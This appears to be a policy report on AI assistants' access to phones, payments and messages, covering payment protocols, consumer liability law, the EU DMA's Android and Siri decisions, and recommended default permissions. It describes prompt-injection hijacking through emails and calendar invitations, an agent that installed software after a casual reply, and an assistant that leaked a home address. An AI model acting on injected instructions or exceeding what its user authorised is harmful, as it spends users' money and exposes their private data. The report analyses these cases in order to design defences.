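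On an iPhone, the operating system enforces confirmation of risky actions, but Apple doesn't appear to have published a separate default for purchases. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked Apple how to keep Siri from carrying out irreversible actions by itself, and an Apple engineer referred the question to another forum. Apple Pay has a firmer barrier, because the user has to authenticate before the phone releases the payment. Siri AI can't do much shopping yet. PYMNTS's *Apple’s AI Catch-Up Plan Turns Siri Into a Gatekeeper* judged that new Wallet features, such as splitting a bill from a photo of the receipt, were the closest Apple came to agent purchasing at its June conference.

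ChatGPT has the clearest rule. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet for dots, its always-on agents, which work in a browser on their own cloud computers. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Only adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro can use the service.

*OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026) describes a purchase in OpenAI's demonstration video. A user asks for a gift costing about $100, and the agent suggests a set at $59.97 before tax. The agent fills in the shop's checkout and stops. An approval screen shows the shop, the item, the $66.30 total, the card and the delivery details. After the user approves with a face or fingerprint check, the card network creates a substitute card number, called a payment token, which the agent enters at the checkout.

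Before that approval, a hijacked agent has no card number to misuse, so the payment system protects the user without relying on the model's judgement. But the approval screen belongs to OpenAI, and the network presumably relies on OpenAI to report honestly that the user approved. Park reports that under OpenAI's terms, the approval covers only what the screen showed, and an important change requires a new one. If the deposit rose from $40 to $80, the agent would have to ask again.

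OpenAI's earlier shopping agent depended more on the model. OpenAI said its safeguards included confirmations for high-impact actions, but warned that the safeguards didn't remove all the risk. It has since withdrawn the agent. Meta's Muse also presents purchases for final approval, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026), but the complaint about the Airbnb booking suggests that it may not always do so.

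Sellers can still refuse an agent's purchase. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that United Airlines plans to block agents from booking tickets and that fraud systems may reject legitimate agent purchases.

### What the user and the shop sign

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules for proving that an assistant had authority to buy something. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and which stop matching if anyone alters the text. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the sequence for a user who is present. For the dinner, it would run like this:

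1. The assistant chooses Friday's table and asks the restaurant for a checkout.
2. The restaurant signs the checkout, which lists what it is selling and the $40 price.
3. The assistant drafts two "mandates". The checkout mandate authorises this booking, and the payment mandate authorises paying for it. Both carry a digital fingerprint of the restaurant's signed checkout, so nobody can attach them to another one.
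4. A "trusted surface" shows the details to the user, checks the user's identity and signs both mandates with the user's key.
5. The company that holds the card details, such as a wallet provider, verifies the payment mandate and issues a token.
6. The assistant gives the token and the checkout mandate to the restaurant, which compares the mandate with the current order and then starts the payment.
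7. The restaurant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the trusted surface to be ordinary software with no language model, because it treats any agent in the transaction as a potential attacker.

A user who won't be available later can sign "open" mandates, which set limits for an order that isn't final yet, such as a table for two at this restaurant on Friday with a deposit of up to $40. The mandates also contain the assistant's public key, so no other program can use them, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the assistant finish. Once the assistant receives the restaurant's checkout, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The restaurant and the wallet provider then check that the order is within the limits.

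If the assistant accepts a hostile email's false claim that the deposit is now $400, the wallet provider should still refuse to issue a token. If a limit leaves something unclear, the restaurant can return an error that brings the user back to approve the order directly.

An AP2 mandate is a much better place for a spending limit than an instruction in the assistant's memory, but it has gaps. The assistant drafts the mandates, so a hijacked assistant could propose a limit of $400, which the user might approve out of habit. To prevent several purchases under one approval, AP2 also forbids an assistant to present another open mandate until the previous one has been rejected. However, this rule depends on the assistant's compliance, even though AP2 is designed on the assumption that the assistant can't be trusted. A careful wallet provider would therefore keep its own count, because otherwise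 two bookings could turn a $40 limit into $80 of spending.

AP2 also allows the assistant's provider to sign with its own key instead of the user's, and one company may play every role in the transaction. The signatures would then show that the company recorded the user's consent, and an outsider would have to trust that record. According to AP2's website, working groups at FIDO, an industry association for authentication standards, will standardise the protocol further.

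ChatGPT Wallet uses a shop's existing checkout page and needs no special integration, so it is easier to introduce, particularly after OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which was retired in March. Fortune (2026) says Instant Checkout was prone to errors and unpopular with merchants because of its fee.

### Mastercard and Visa in late 2026

Both networks helped build ChatGPT Wallet, so people can already use either network's credit cards there if they approve each purchase. The networks differ more in how far they have got with purchases that users don't approve one by one.

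| | Mastercard | Visa |
|---|---|---|
| Buying without approval each time | Available since September through a virtual card | Planned for ChatGPT |
| Limits the user can set | Amount, permitted retailers, or approval before checkout | Spending caps, permitted merchants and approval rules, all planned for ChatGPT |
| Wider scheme | Agent Pay, which forms part of its partnership with OpenAI | Visa Intelligent Commerce, which Visa described in September as still being deployed |

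PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026) announced the Mastercard option, a joint project with Alchemy, which supplies blockchain infrastructure. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described Visa's plans for ChatGPT, but in November OpenAI still presented purchases within preset limits as a future step. Visa has a separate wallet for agents, Visa CLI, and PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports a new version on 22 November.

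Demand for unattended purchases is uncertain. Sataua reports that only 7% of fashion shoppers in a US and UK survey would let an assistant buy without approval under conditions they had set. ACI Worldwide, a payments company, commissioned the survey. People may feel differently about a restaurant deposit than about clothes, but the figure gives little support to making unattended purchases the default.

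The form of the limit matters too. A $50 cap on each purchase still allows a loss of $500 over ten purchases. A $50 monthly cap limits the loss to $50 a month, but the user may have to raise it to pay an ordinary bill.

### Who loses the money in the United States?

An assistant might book the wrong restaurant and pay an $80 deposit that the restaurant won't refund. If it paid by debit card, the main American rules are in Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. When a transfer is "unauthorized", a consumer who promptly reports a lost or stolen card generally owes no more than $50, but one who reports it late can owe $500 or more.

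The assistant's mistake probably doesn't count as an unauthorised transfer. *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, an older version of the regulation with the same basic definition, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. It excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. If someone lends a relative a debit card for groceries and the relative also buys a television, the cardholder is normally responsible to the bank for both.

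A legal alert on Mondaq applies the same reasoning to AI. According to the alert, the law presumes a payment is authorised if the consumer supplied the credentials, even when the agent exceeded what the consumer intended, and the dispute between user and bank is "largely settled". That seems right for someone who types a debit card number into an assistant, but it is less certain for prompt injection. Regulation E's official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the card or code through fraud, but an attacker who sends a hostile email can get the assistant to use the card without ever obtaining it.

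Calling the assistant a tool might not help the user either. The appeals judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* used that description when interpreting computer-access laws. A court that took the same view of a payment could conclude that the consumer had made the transfer and that no other "person" was involved.

The Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority can exist when the cardholder's conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that someone may buy on their behalf. A user who gives an assistant a card to make purchases may have created that impression.

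This law matters for ChatGPT Wallet, which Park says accepts credit cards but not debit cards. If the approval screen showed $40 and the charge was $80, the user has good evidence that the approval didn't cover the charge. The user's argument is much weaker if the screen showed the wrong restaurant and they approved it anyway. OpenAI says cardholders keep their existing protection for eligible disputes, such as over a defective item, but a restaurant that held the table as requested hasn't supplied anything defective.

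### Who loses it in the European Union?

The EU ties approval more closely to the individual payment. Its second Payment Services Directive generally requires strong customer authentication when someone starts an electronic payment. The payer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication must also be linked to a particular amount and recipient, so approving €40 to one restaurant can't authenticate a payment of €80 to another.

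Banks may skip the check for some online payments of up to €30, and for larger ones they assess as low-risk, so a €40 deposit might go through without it. A user can also authenticate once when setting up an arrangement that lets a merchant take later payments.

If the user didn't authorise a payment, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. A record of the card's use doesn't by itself prove that the user authorised the payment. The user may owe up to €50 if the card was lost, stolen or misused, and the whole amount if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the user owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

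These rules help most when the assistant pays more than the user approved or pays someone else. They don't help much when the user approves a €40 booking by fingerprint without noticing that it is for the wrong Friday, because the amount and recipient still match what the user approved.

EU law can also allow a refund if the user agreed in advance to a card payment without knowing its exact amount and the merchant took more than the user could reasonably have expected. The user has eight weeks to ask for the refund. Someone who told an assistant to "pay whatever deposit they want" might recover a €400 deposit, but would find it harder to recover a €60 one.

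### When the user authorised the assistant but not the purchase

Under the EU directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. It is unclear whether a general instruction to an assistant can count as that consent. A bank might argue that a user who gave the assistant a PIN and access to login codes was grossly negligent. The user could reply that the maker designed the assistant to work that way.

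American law leaves the user and the assistant's maker to resolve more of the dispute between themselves, which Mondaq considers the larger legal risk. The maker's terms may already assign responsibility to the user, as Google's warnings and Meta's terms do. Whether courts would enforce such terms after a serious software error is separate from whether the bank must refund the money.

Mastercard's answer so far is a record called Verifiable Intent, which documents who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy. When Sataua asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard referred to this record but didn't name a party. AP2 also produces evidence for disputes but leaves others to decide how to resolve them.

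Such evidence is most useful when the assistant broke a recorded limit. If the user signed for $40 and the restaurant charged $80, someone failed to make a required check. But if the user signed for "a table on Friday, up to $100" to avoid further questions, the record would support the restaurant's claim to the $80, even though the user meant to pay only $40 for dinner with Lisa.

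## Must rival assistants get the same access?

On an Android phone, ChatGPT cannot have the same access as Gemini, even if the owner wants it to. Google has until August 2027 to change this in the European Union. The obligation comes from Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on gatekeepers, very large platform companies with special duties. The European Commission enforces the law and has applied it to Android, Windows and the iPhone's iOS, but not to macOS.

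### What Article 6(7) requires

According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, a gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own services use. If Gemini can run functions inside other apps, for example, rival assistants must be able to do so too. A gatekeeper doesn't have to share a feature that its own assistant can't use, so it can also comply by withholding the feature from every assistant, including its own.

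The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) makes the economic case for requiring vendors to give rival assistants access. Most people carry only one phone, so a company that wants to offer them an assistant needs access to that phone. Ordinary antitrust cases could force a vendor to provide this access, but Bruegel notes that they can take a decade to produce a remedy.

As an exception, the law lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features, if it can justify them. The Commission read this narrowly in March 2025, when it told Apple how to open the iPhone to other companies' headphones and watches. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission found that legislators had considered and rejected cyber security and data protection as justifications,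 leaving only integrity.

That reading is difficult to apply to assistants. A prompt injection can leak the user's messages while the operating system works as designed, so it is hard to say that the attack has damaged the system's integrity.

Companies that break the DMA risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. The Commission can also issue a "specification decision", which tells a gatekeeper what it must do without ruling on whether it has broken the law. The decision is binding but carries no fine.

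### Eleven Android features

The European Commission opened specification proceedings on Android and AI in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted its decision on 16 July. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, named after Google's parent company, lists 11 features that Google must open. Six will be available to any app with the user's consent, and Google may require certification for the other five.

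| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Always-on wake word | Answer to its own phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Android's on-device models | Use Google's Gemini Nano models on the phone | No |
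| Other on-device models | Run its own models on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |
| Centralised app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions without being asked, as Magic Cue does | Yes |
| Structured integration | Run declared app functions | Yes |
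| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |

Commentators sometimes give other totals. Wolters Kluwer, for instance, counts 12 features in the decision and 13 in the April draft.

Suppose that in September 2027 a user in Paris wants ChatGPT to reschedule Thursday's dinner. If OpenAI supports these features, the user could wake ChatGPT by voice and let it see the booking on the screen. ChatGPT might need certification before it could search the calendar through Android's shared app data or change the booking in the restaurant's app. Google also has to make several of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar, Messages and Phone, available for such tasks.

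Rivals' access must work as well as Google's own. Google can't add unnecessarily cumbersome settings or reserve a feature for the default assistant, as Android now does with access to the screen. When Google gives Gemini a new function within one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time. The rules also cover Android phones from other manufacturers.

Those manufacturers may still choose which assistant comes installed and which is the default, and may charge for the placement, so Samsung could keep favouring its partners. If people treat assistants as they treated search engines in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most will keep the one that came with their phone, even if rivals have equal permissions. Equal access still helps the people who switch, and it lets rivals offer an assistant worth switching to.

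Both the user and the other app have to agree to share declared functions and stored data. The Commission's description of screen automation mentions only the user's consent, which may worry developers like those who blocked the Doubao phone.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, also applies. Its data minimisation principle bars collecting more personal data than a purpose requires. An assistant's maker would break the law by copying all of a user's conversations to reschedule one dinner. But Android would not necessarily block the copying, because the maker's legal duty is separate from the operating system's technical limits.

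### How certification will work

Google has to set up the certification programme before the features open.

| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms, so that the Commission and other companies can comment |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the features, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

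Independent certifiers will assess applications alongside Google. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks, so a company that applies on the first day should have its answer by the end of May 2027, two months before the features have to open.

The Commission limits the criteria to privacy, security and integrity, and forbids further commercial requirements. Conditions that Wolters Kluwer quotes from the measures require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer to keep up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring how well the assistant resists them.

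Another condition is that an assistant should have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret and act on the user's intent. This condition has little to do with safety. A simple assistant that reads messages aloud to a blind user and never acts on its own could be safer than Gemini and still fail to meet it. Its developer might then have to use the separate process that the Commission requires for other kinds of service.

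Google has not yet published its terms, so "adequately hardened" could mean very different things. An assistant might only have to resist a fixed list of known attacks, or it might have to resist attackers who adapt to its defences. The *AutoDojo* experiments showed that this difference matters.

A certificate also describes an assistant only as it was when tested, and its maker can replace the underlying model the next day. Google will be able to suspend a certified assistant temporarily if Google has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer objects that the measures don't specify how strong that evidence must be.

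Certification will work as a default that users can override. The Commission says they can always consent to any of the 11 features for an assistant they choose to install, and Google confirms that this includes giving screen automation to an uncertified app.

### Google's objections

Kleidermacher and Liderman, who work on Android security at Google, set out the company's case against the decision in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026). They welcome certification in principle but argue that the decision leaves dangerous gaps.

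They worry most about live access to the microphone, camera and screen, which Google must offer to any app without certification. They call this "continuous, hidden background access". "Hidden" seems too strong, because the Commission applies the same conditions for user consent and awareness to rivals as to Google. If Android shows the user when Gemini is listening, it must also show when a rival is listening.

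This is still Google's best objection. The screen can show Lisa's messages, a bank balance or a login code. Yet the decision lets Google require certification before an assistant can switch off Bluetooth, but not before it can watch the screen. The complaints about Muse also suggest that people grant this kind of access during set-up without realising what it covers.

Google also objects to the bypass, which Kleidermacher and Liderman describe as a gift to scammers. A caller posing as the bank could talk a frightened customer through the settings. Research on approval prompts supports this concern. The post's fraud figures, such as worldwide losses of $442 billion in a year, are less useful because they cover all kinds of scams and don't show how many involved an assistant's permissions.

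Some of this danger already exists without the bypass, because Android users can give an ordinary app similar control as an accessibility service. If Google removed the bypass, users who trusted an uncertified assistant would again have no say. Google could make the bypass safer with a clear warning or a short delay, provided the Commission didn't consider these unnecessary friction.

The remaining dispute is over who certifies apps. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that outside certifiers could admit an app "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". That is hard to reconcile with Wolters Kluwer's account of the measures, in which Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications, appoints the body that hears appeals, and apparently lacks only a veto over each application.

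Google's post asks that Google and device makers keep the authority to approve, suspend and revoke access, with Google conducting the final review, informed by outside assessments. Google has some claim to this role, because it sees attacks across a huge number of phones and users blame Android when something goes wrong. Kleidermacher and Liderman also argue that other companies lack Google's incentive to keep devices safe, and they may be right. But Google would be deciding whether competitors may do what Gemini does, and it has an incentive to keep Gemini ahead.

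Twelve security specialists signed the post. They support Google's call to consult security experts, which is a weaker position than supporting a Google veto. They have relevant expertise, but several work for testing companies, such as DEKRA, Applus+ and SGS, that might be paid to do some of the certifying.

DEKRA also points to a conflict between EU laws. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to limit the products' exposure to attack, while the DMA requires Google to open powerful features to more companies. Narrow permissions would reduce the conflict. Allowing a user to let ChatGPT change one booking through a declared function would open much less of Android than allowing ChatGPT to operate the whole screen.

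The European Commission accepts some of this risk mainly because of Google's position in the market. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone, and the Commission says that Google already uses this reach to distribute Gemini while keeping the most useful features almost entirely for itself. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says the measures include "robust safeguards" for privacy and security, but their strength will depend largely on terms that Google has yet to write.

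Google announced on 29 September that it was appealing. Its statement was mostly about a separate decision, issued on the same day in July as the Android one, that requires it to share search data. But Google challenged both orders at the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Under EU law, an appeal doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders it, and the deadlines stand for now.

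### Should Google examine its competitors?

Google's critics think the Commission has already given Google too much control. The five features that may require certification are the ones a rival needs most, because they let an assistant find information and act on it. Wolters Kluwer points out that a competitor can't match Gemini on these features until it passes a test that Google designed.

The Commission was much stricter with Apple in 2025. It wrote that choosing who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also rejected trust as a reason for refusing access, saying that outsiders can't verify a gatekeeper's judgement of whom to trust. Yet Google may now ask whether a rival's developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities and has suitable procedures, which comes close to asking whether Google trusts the developer.

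Wolters Kluwer thinks the more likely explanation is that the Commission sees assistants as a different kind of risk from headphones and watches. That would be a sensible reason to change course, since a badly made assistant could delete all of a user's email, which headphones can't do. The objection to letting Google both set the requirements and decide who meets them still applies.

Outsiders will also find it harder to check Google's work than they would have under the April draft. The draft required Google to supply a publishable version of every progress report when the report was due. The final measures require this only for the final report on each feature, and Google has to produce public versions of the others only if the Commission asks. The final measures also replace several requirements to provide a particular programming interface with requirements to achieve a result. A rival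 can test an interface for itself, but to show that its access is as good as Gemini's, it needs a comparison with Gemini.

One remedy would be to put Gemini through the same tests, with the same outside certifiers and pass mark. Google would then have a reason to set the standard carefully, because Gemini would also fail an almost impossible one. The Commission requires non-discriminatory criteria, but its explanation of the decision doesn't mention certifying Gemini.

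Gemini has been attacked through calendar invitations and text messages, so its record doesn't justify exempting it. If a stranger's message makes an assistant open the windows in a user's home, the harm is the same whether or not the assistant comes from the company that makes the operating system.

Google could reply that it can inspect Gemini's code and repair it within hours, while it has no access to a rival's servers. This might justify asking rivals for more evidence, such as an outside audit or a promise to report incidents quickly, but it wouldn't justify holding Gemini to a lower standard for resisting attacks. Common tests could still be unfair if they rewarded a design that only Google uses, for example by requiring a protected cloud service built like its own, so someone other than Google would need a say in writing the tests.

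### Why EU iPhones don't have Siri AI

Apple faces the same obligation and has responded by keeping its new assistant, Siri AI, off iPhones and iPads in the EU. It announced the decision in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) on 8 June, the day it introduced Siri AI. The decision also covers Apple Watches, because they depend on a paired iPhone. EU users can have Siri AI on a Mac, where Article 6(7) doesn't apply.

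Apple said that under the regulators' reading of the law, it would have to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app as soon as Siri AI launched. It had proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. Under the proposal, Apple would have launched Siri AI in the EU and introduced the intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this and every other proposal Apple made.

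Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Associated Press, 2026). He compared the Commission to a police officer who can't excuse a driver from the speed limit. In a fuller version of the statement, quoted in MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026), the Commission said that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards.

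Apple and the Commission may well be describing the same proposal, under which Siri AI would have had full access from the first day and its rivals would have caught up over 18 months. Apple calls this a gradual rollout, while the Commission sees it as a temporary exemption. The Commission has good reason to care about the delay, because many people would have grown used to Siri AI before they could try anything comparable, and research on defaults suggests that few would then have switched.

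But the speed-limit comparison looks weaker after the Android decision five weeks later, which gave Google more than a year to open its features to rivals while Gemini keeps its access. The cases differ because Gemini was already on people's phones and Google now has a binding plan with dates, but the Commission can evidently accept a transition when it sets the terms.

Apple's warning about nearly unlimited access also applies more to the April draft for Android than to the final decision, which added certification for the five restricted features. The decision binds only Google, but Apple could reasonably ask for similar terms. It filed a long response to the Android draft, citing its "significant interest" as a maker of operating systems.

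The Trusted System Agent could check each request an assistant makes, so it might block a certified assistant that a hostile email had just taken over. Certification can't do this because it happens before the assistant gets access. But the agent would also put Apple between its rivals and their users on every request, much as Siri now stands between ChatGPT and the iPhone's owner. Apple has published too little about the design for outsiders to judge which effect would be greater. The Commission refused a request for its correspondence and meeting notes on the proposal, according to AsktheEU's *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent"*.

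Talks have continued, and Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reported on 1 July that Tim Cook had spoken with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief. Later that month the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its status as a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store (SCL, *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA*, 2026). Apple has separately asked the court to overturn the 2025 decisions on connected devices and developers' requests for access (MLex, *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA*, 2025). Siri AI is still unavailable on EU iPhones, and Apple has given no date for its release there.

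For now, the rule has made access equal on the iPhone by leaving everyone without the feature. People who would have used Siri AI lose out, including those who find a touchscreen hard to operate. But the rule also keeps the market open for rivals that may arrive later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the feature is unavailable and whether those rivals appear.

### Britain, Japan and the United States

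Other countries have gone less far. In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2025) designated Google's mobile platform, including Android, as having "strategic market status". The designation allows the CMA to impose rules on Google but doesn't by itself give ChatGPT any of Gemini's permissions.

Japan's smartphone competition law, which took full effect in December 2025, comes closer to the DMA. It forbids Apple and Google to stop other companies from using operating-system functions as effectively as Apple and Google do. Its possible justifications for refusing access include cybersecurity, privacy and the protection of children, so a vendor needn't argue that every threat to a user's messages also threatens the system's integrity. Apple has since let iPhone owners in Japan open another company's voice assistant with the side button, but this change doesn't let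 that assistant search the user's messages or act in other apps.

The United States has no federal law like Article 6(7). In September 2025 the judge in the Google search case barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for several products, including the Gemini app. A phone maker can therefore install a rival alongside Gemini and build it into its own software, as Samsung did with Perplexity. An American who installs the same assistant from the app store has no comparable right to give it the access Gemini has.

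## What defaults should an alignment-minded vendor ship?

A rule that gives ChatGPT the same access as Gemini doesn't settle how much access either should have on a new phone. A vendor could follow the rule by opening almost everything to both, or almost nothing.

An alignment-minded vendor wants an assistant that serves its user, stays within what the user authorised, and does limited damage if someone deceives it or its training has failed. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it falls for a prompt injection, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. The vendor's settings will outlast today's models, and it can't know which failure will come next, but a missing permission blocks the action in all four cases. *Empirical Evaluation of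 Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) adds that this protection should hold as agents become more capable, because better reasoning doesn't let an agent use a credential that nobody issued.

A vendor can also cite safety to protect its business. When Apple (2026) withheld Siri AI from iPhones in the EU, its software chief, Craig Federighi, blamed regulators' "refusal to engage constructively on solutions that preserve privacy and security". Letting other companies' software read private messages is a legitimate worry, but Siri AI reads them too. A restriction is a safety measure if the vendor can say whom it protects and would accept the same restriction on its own assistant. Permissive defaults can also serve the business, because people use an assistant more if it can read everything from the first day.

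### Everything off until requested

Signal and EFF hold versions of this position. At a Chaos Computer Club event, Signal's Meredith Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari proposed letting developers mark an app as sensitive, which would keep assistants out by default. Users would then decide app by app whether to allow access. EFF wants built-in AI kept out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. Microsoft does something similar in its Windows preview, where the agent features are off by default.

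The main reason to start with everything off is that users may not know what the software is doing. In Chalmers' *Signal and the fight for private communication*, Tiwari argues that millions of people won't realise that software may be capturing what they do every few seconds. Starting with everything off also protects people like Lisa, whom nobody asks for permission.

An opt-in default doesn't by itself limit how much a user shares after agreeing. On Windows, a user who agrees to share files shares six folders at once. Some people who would benefit from the assistant will also never find the switch that turns it on.

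### Broad reading, with confirmation before acting

Once the user turns on Siri AI, Apple's default lets it search most of the phone but makes it stop before risky actions. The user often can't say in advance which email holds the booking reference, and finding it is much of what they want the assistant to do. A finished message is also easier to judge than a list of data sources. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it, both of which a person can judge when looking at a specific action.

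But by the time an assistant asks for confirmation, it has already read the user's private material, and some of that can end up in what it sends. Michael and Roesner cite a September report in the *Guardian* that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and that a buyer went to his house. Even if an assistant shows the user such a message before sending it, the user still has to notice the address.

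### Rights created for each task

This position comes mainly from researchers. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, an agent's needs become clear only when someone gives it a task. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) argues that the agent's rights for that task should also depend on where an instruction comes from, so a document the agent reads shouldn't have the same authority as the user to choose a destination or widen access.

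Rights created for a task can still be too narrow or too broad, and the vendor can't rely on the agent to choose tools no more powerful than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. None of the four operating systems yet grants task-specific rights by default for everyday requests, although Microsoft's containers let developers build something close.

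### Broad access with an automated judge

Anthropic has gone furthest with this approach. In late October it began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

Anthropic compares the judge with real users, who often approve things carelessly. In the experiment where 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't fall during long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different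 work.

In most of the cases it missed, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic itself advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the stakes are high. Nobody can undo a message once Lisa has read it, whereas a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file.

An automated reviewer that passes difficult cases to the user also depends on the user's attention. In one part of Yan's simulation, the reviewer correctly passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

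### A dinner, a reminder and a drive

| Position | "Move Thursday's dinner" | An unrequested reminder to answer Lisa | "Tell Lisa I'm ten minutes late", said while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off until requested | Works once the user has changed several settings | Appears only if the user set it up | Fails if the user didn't set it up before the drive |
| Broad reading, confirmed actions | Works, with approval for the message and the payment | Works, but the assistant has to keep reading messages | Works if the spoken confirmation is clear |
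| Rights for each task | Works well, because the request names the day, the person and the amount | There is no request from which to derive the rights | Works well, with one recipient and one message |
| Automated judge | Works with few interruptions, but the wrong booking may get through | The judge has no instruction to compare the reading with | Works without a reply, but a misheard name may get through |

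Reminders are the hardest case for task-based rights. The user can solve this by creating the task, for example by saying, "This week, remind me if I haven't answered Lisa by evening," which gives the assistant a person, a purpose and an end date. Without such a request, a proactive feature should run only on the device and in apps the user has chosen, and it should suggest actions but never take them. This last rule is a judgement, and it would make some reminders less useful.

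Driving makes confirmation less reliable, because the user can't read the screen and may answer without thinking. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that began installing software after a casual reply. A researcher asked the agent for its insights at the end of the day, and it recommended software that the team had decided against six hours earlier. The researcher said "Continué", meaning "go on". The agent replied that it would install the software "with your approval" and ran the first installation command in the same turn.

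When the user is driving, a spoken confirmation should repeat the recipient and the message, and accept only a specific answer such as "send it". If the answer is unclear, the assistant can keep the draft until the car has stopped. Reading messages aloud is less risky and doesn't have to involve a server. EFF quotes Apple as saying that Siri does this on the user's device.

### Recommended defaults

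The recommendations below combine the four positions. Sensitive access is off by default, the user's request grants permissions where the operating system can enforce them, and the user confirms steps that are hard to undo. An automated judge can add a check, but its approval doesn't replace the user's for those steps.

No study has tested this combination of defaults as a whole, so the combination is a judgement. "Strong" means several studies support the reason given, "moderate" means the support comes from related products or documented cases, and "weak" means the support is a single demonstration. "Judgement" marks a choice without direct evidence.

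| Access | Starting state | Scope | Expiry | Confirmation | Reason and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | Off; the user chooses at the first request that needs it | Chosen apps, then only the conversation the request concerns | End of the task | Once for each app | Many people keep a default they don't notice: strong. Limit to one conversation: judgement |
| Sending messages | Drafts only | One text to one recipient | When sent | Every message, showing the exact text and recipient | Fuller prompts catch more mistakes: moderate |
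| Files | Off, except for attachments | Files or a folder the user picks, with changes the user can undo | End of the task | Before permanent deletion or sharing | Agents have damaged users' files: moderate |
| Payments | Off | One recipient and a maximum amount | One purchase | Every purchase, enforced by the device or the bank | People approve purchases they didn't request and may bear the loss: moderate |
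| Screen and microphone | Off until the user summons the assistant | The current window and the spoken request | End of the answer | The summons is enough, but a sign stays visible | The screen can expose any app, as with Muse and Signal: moderate |
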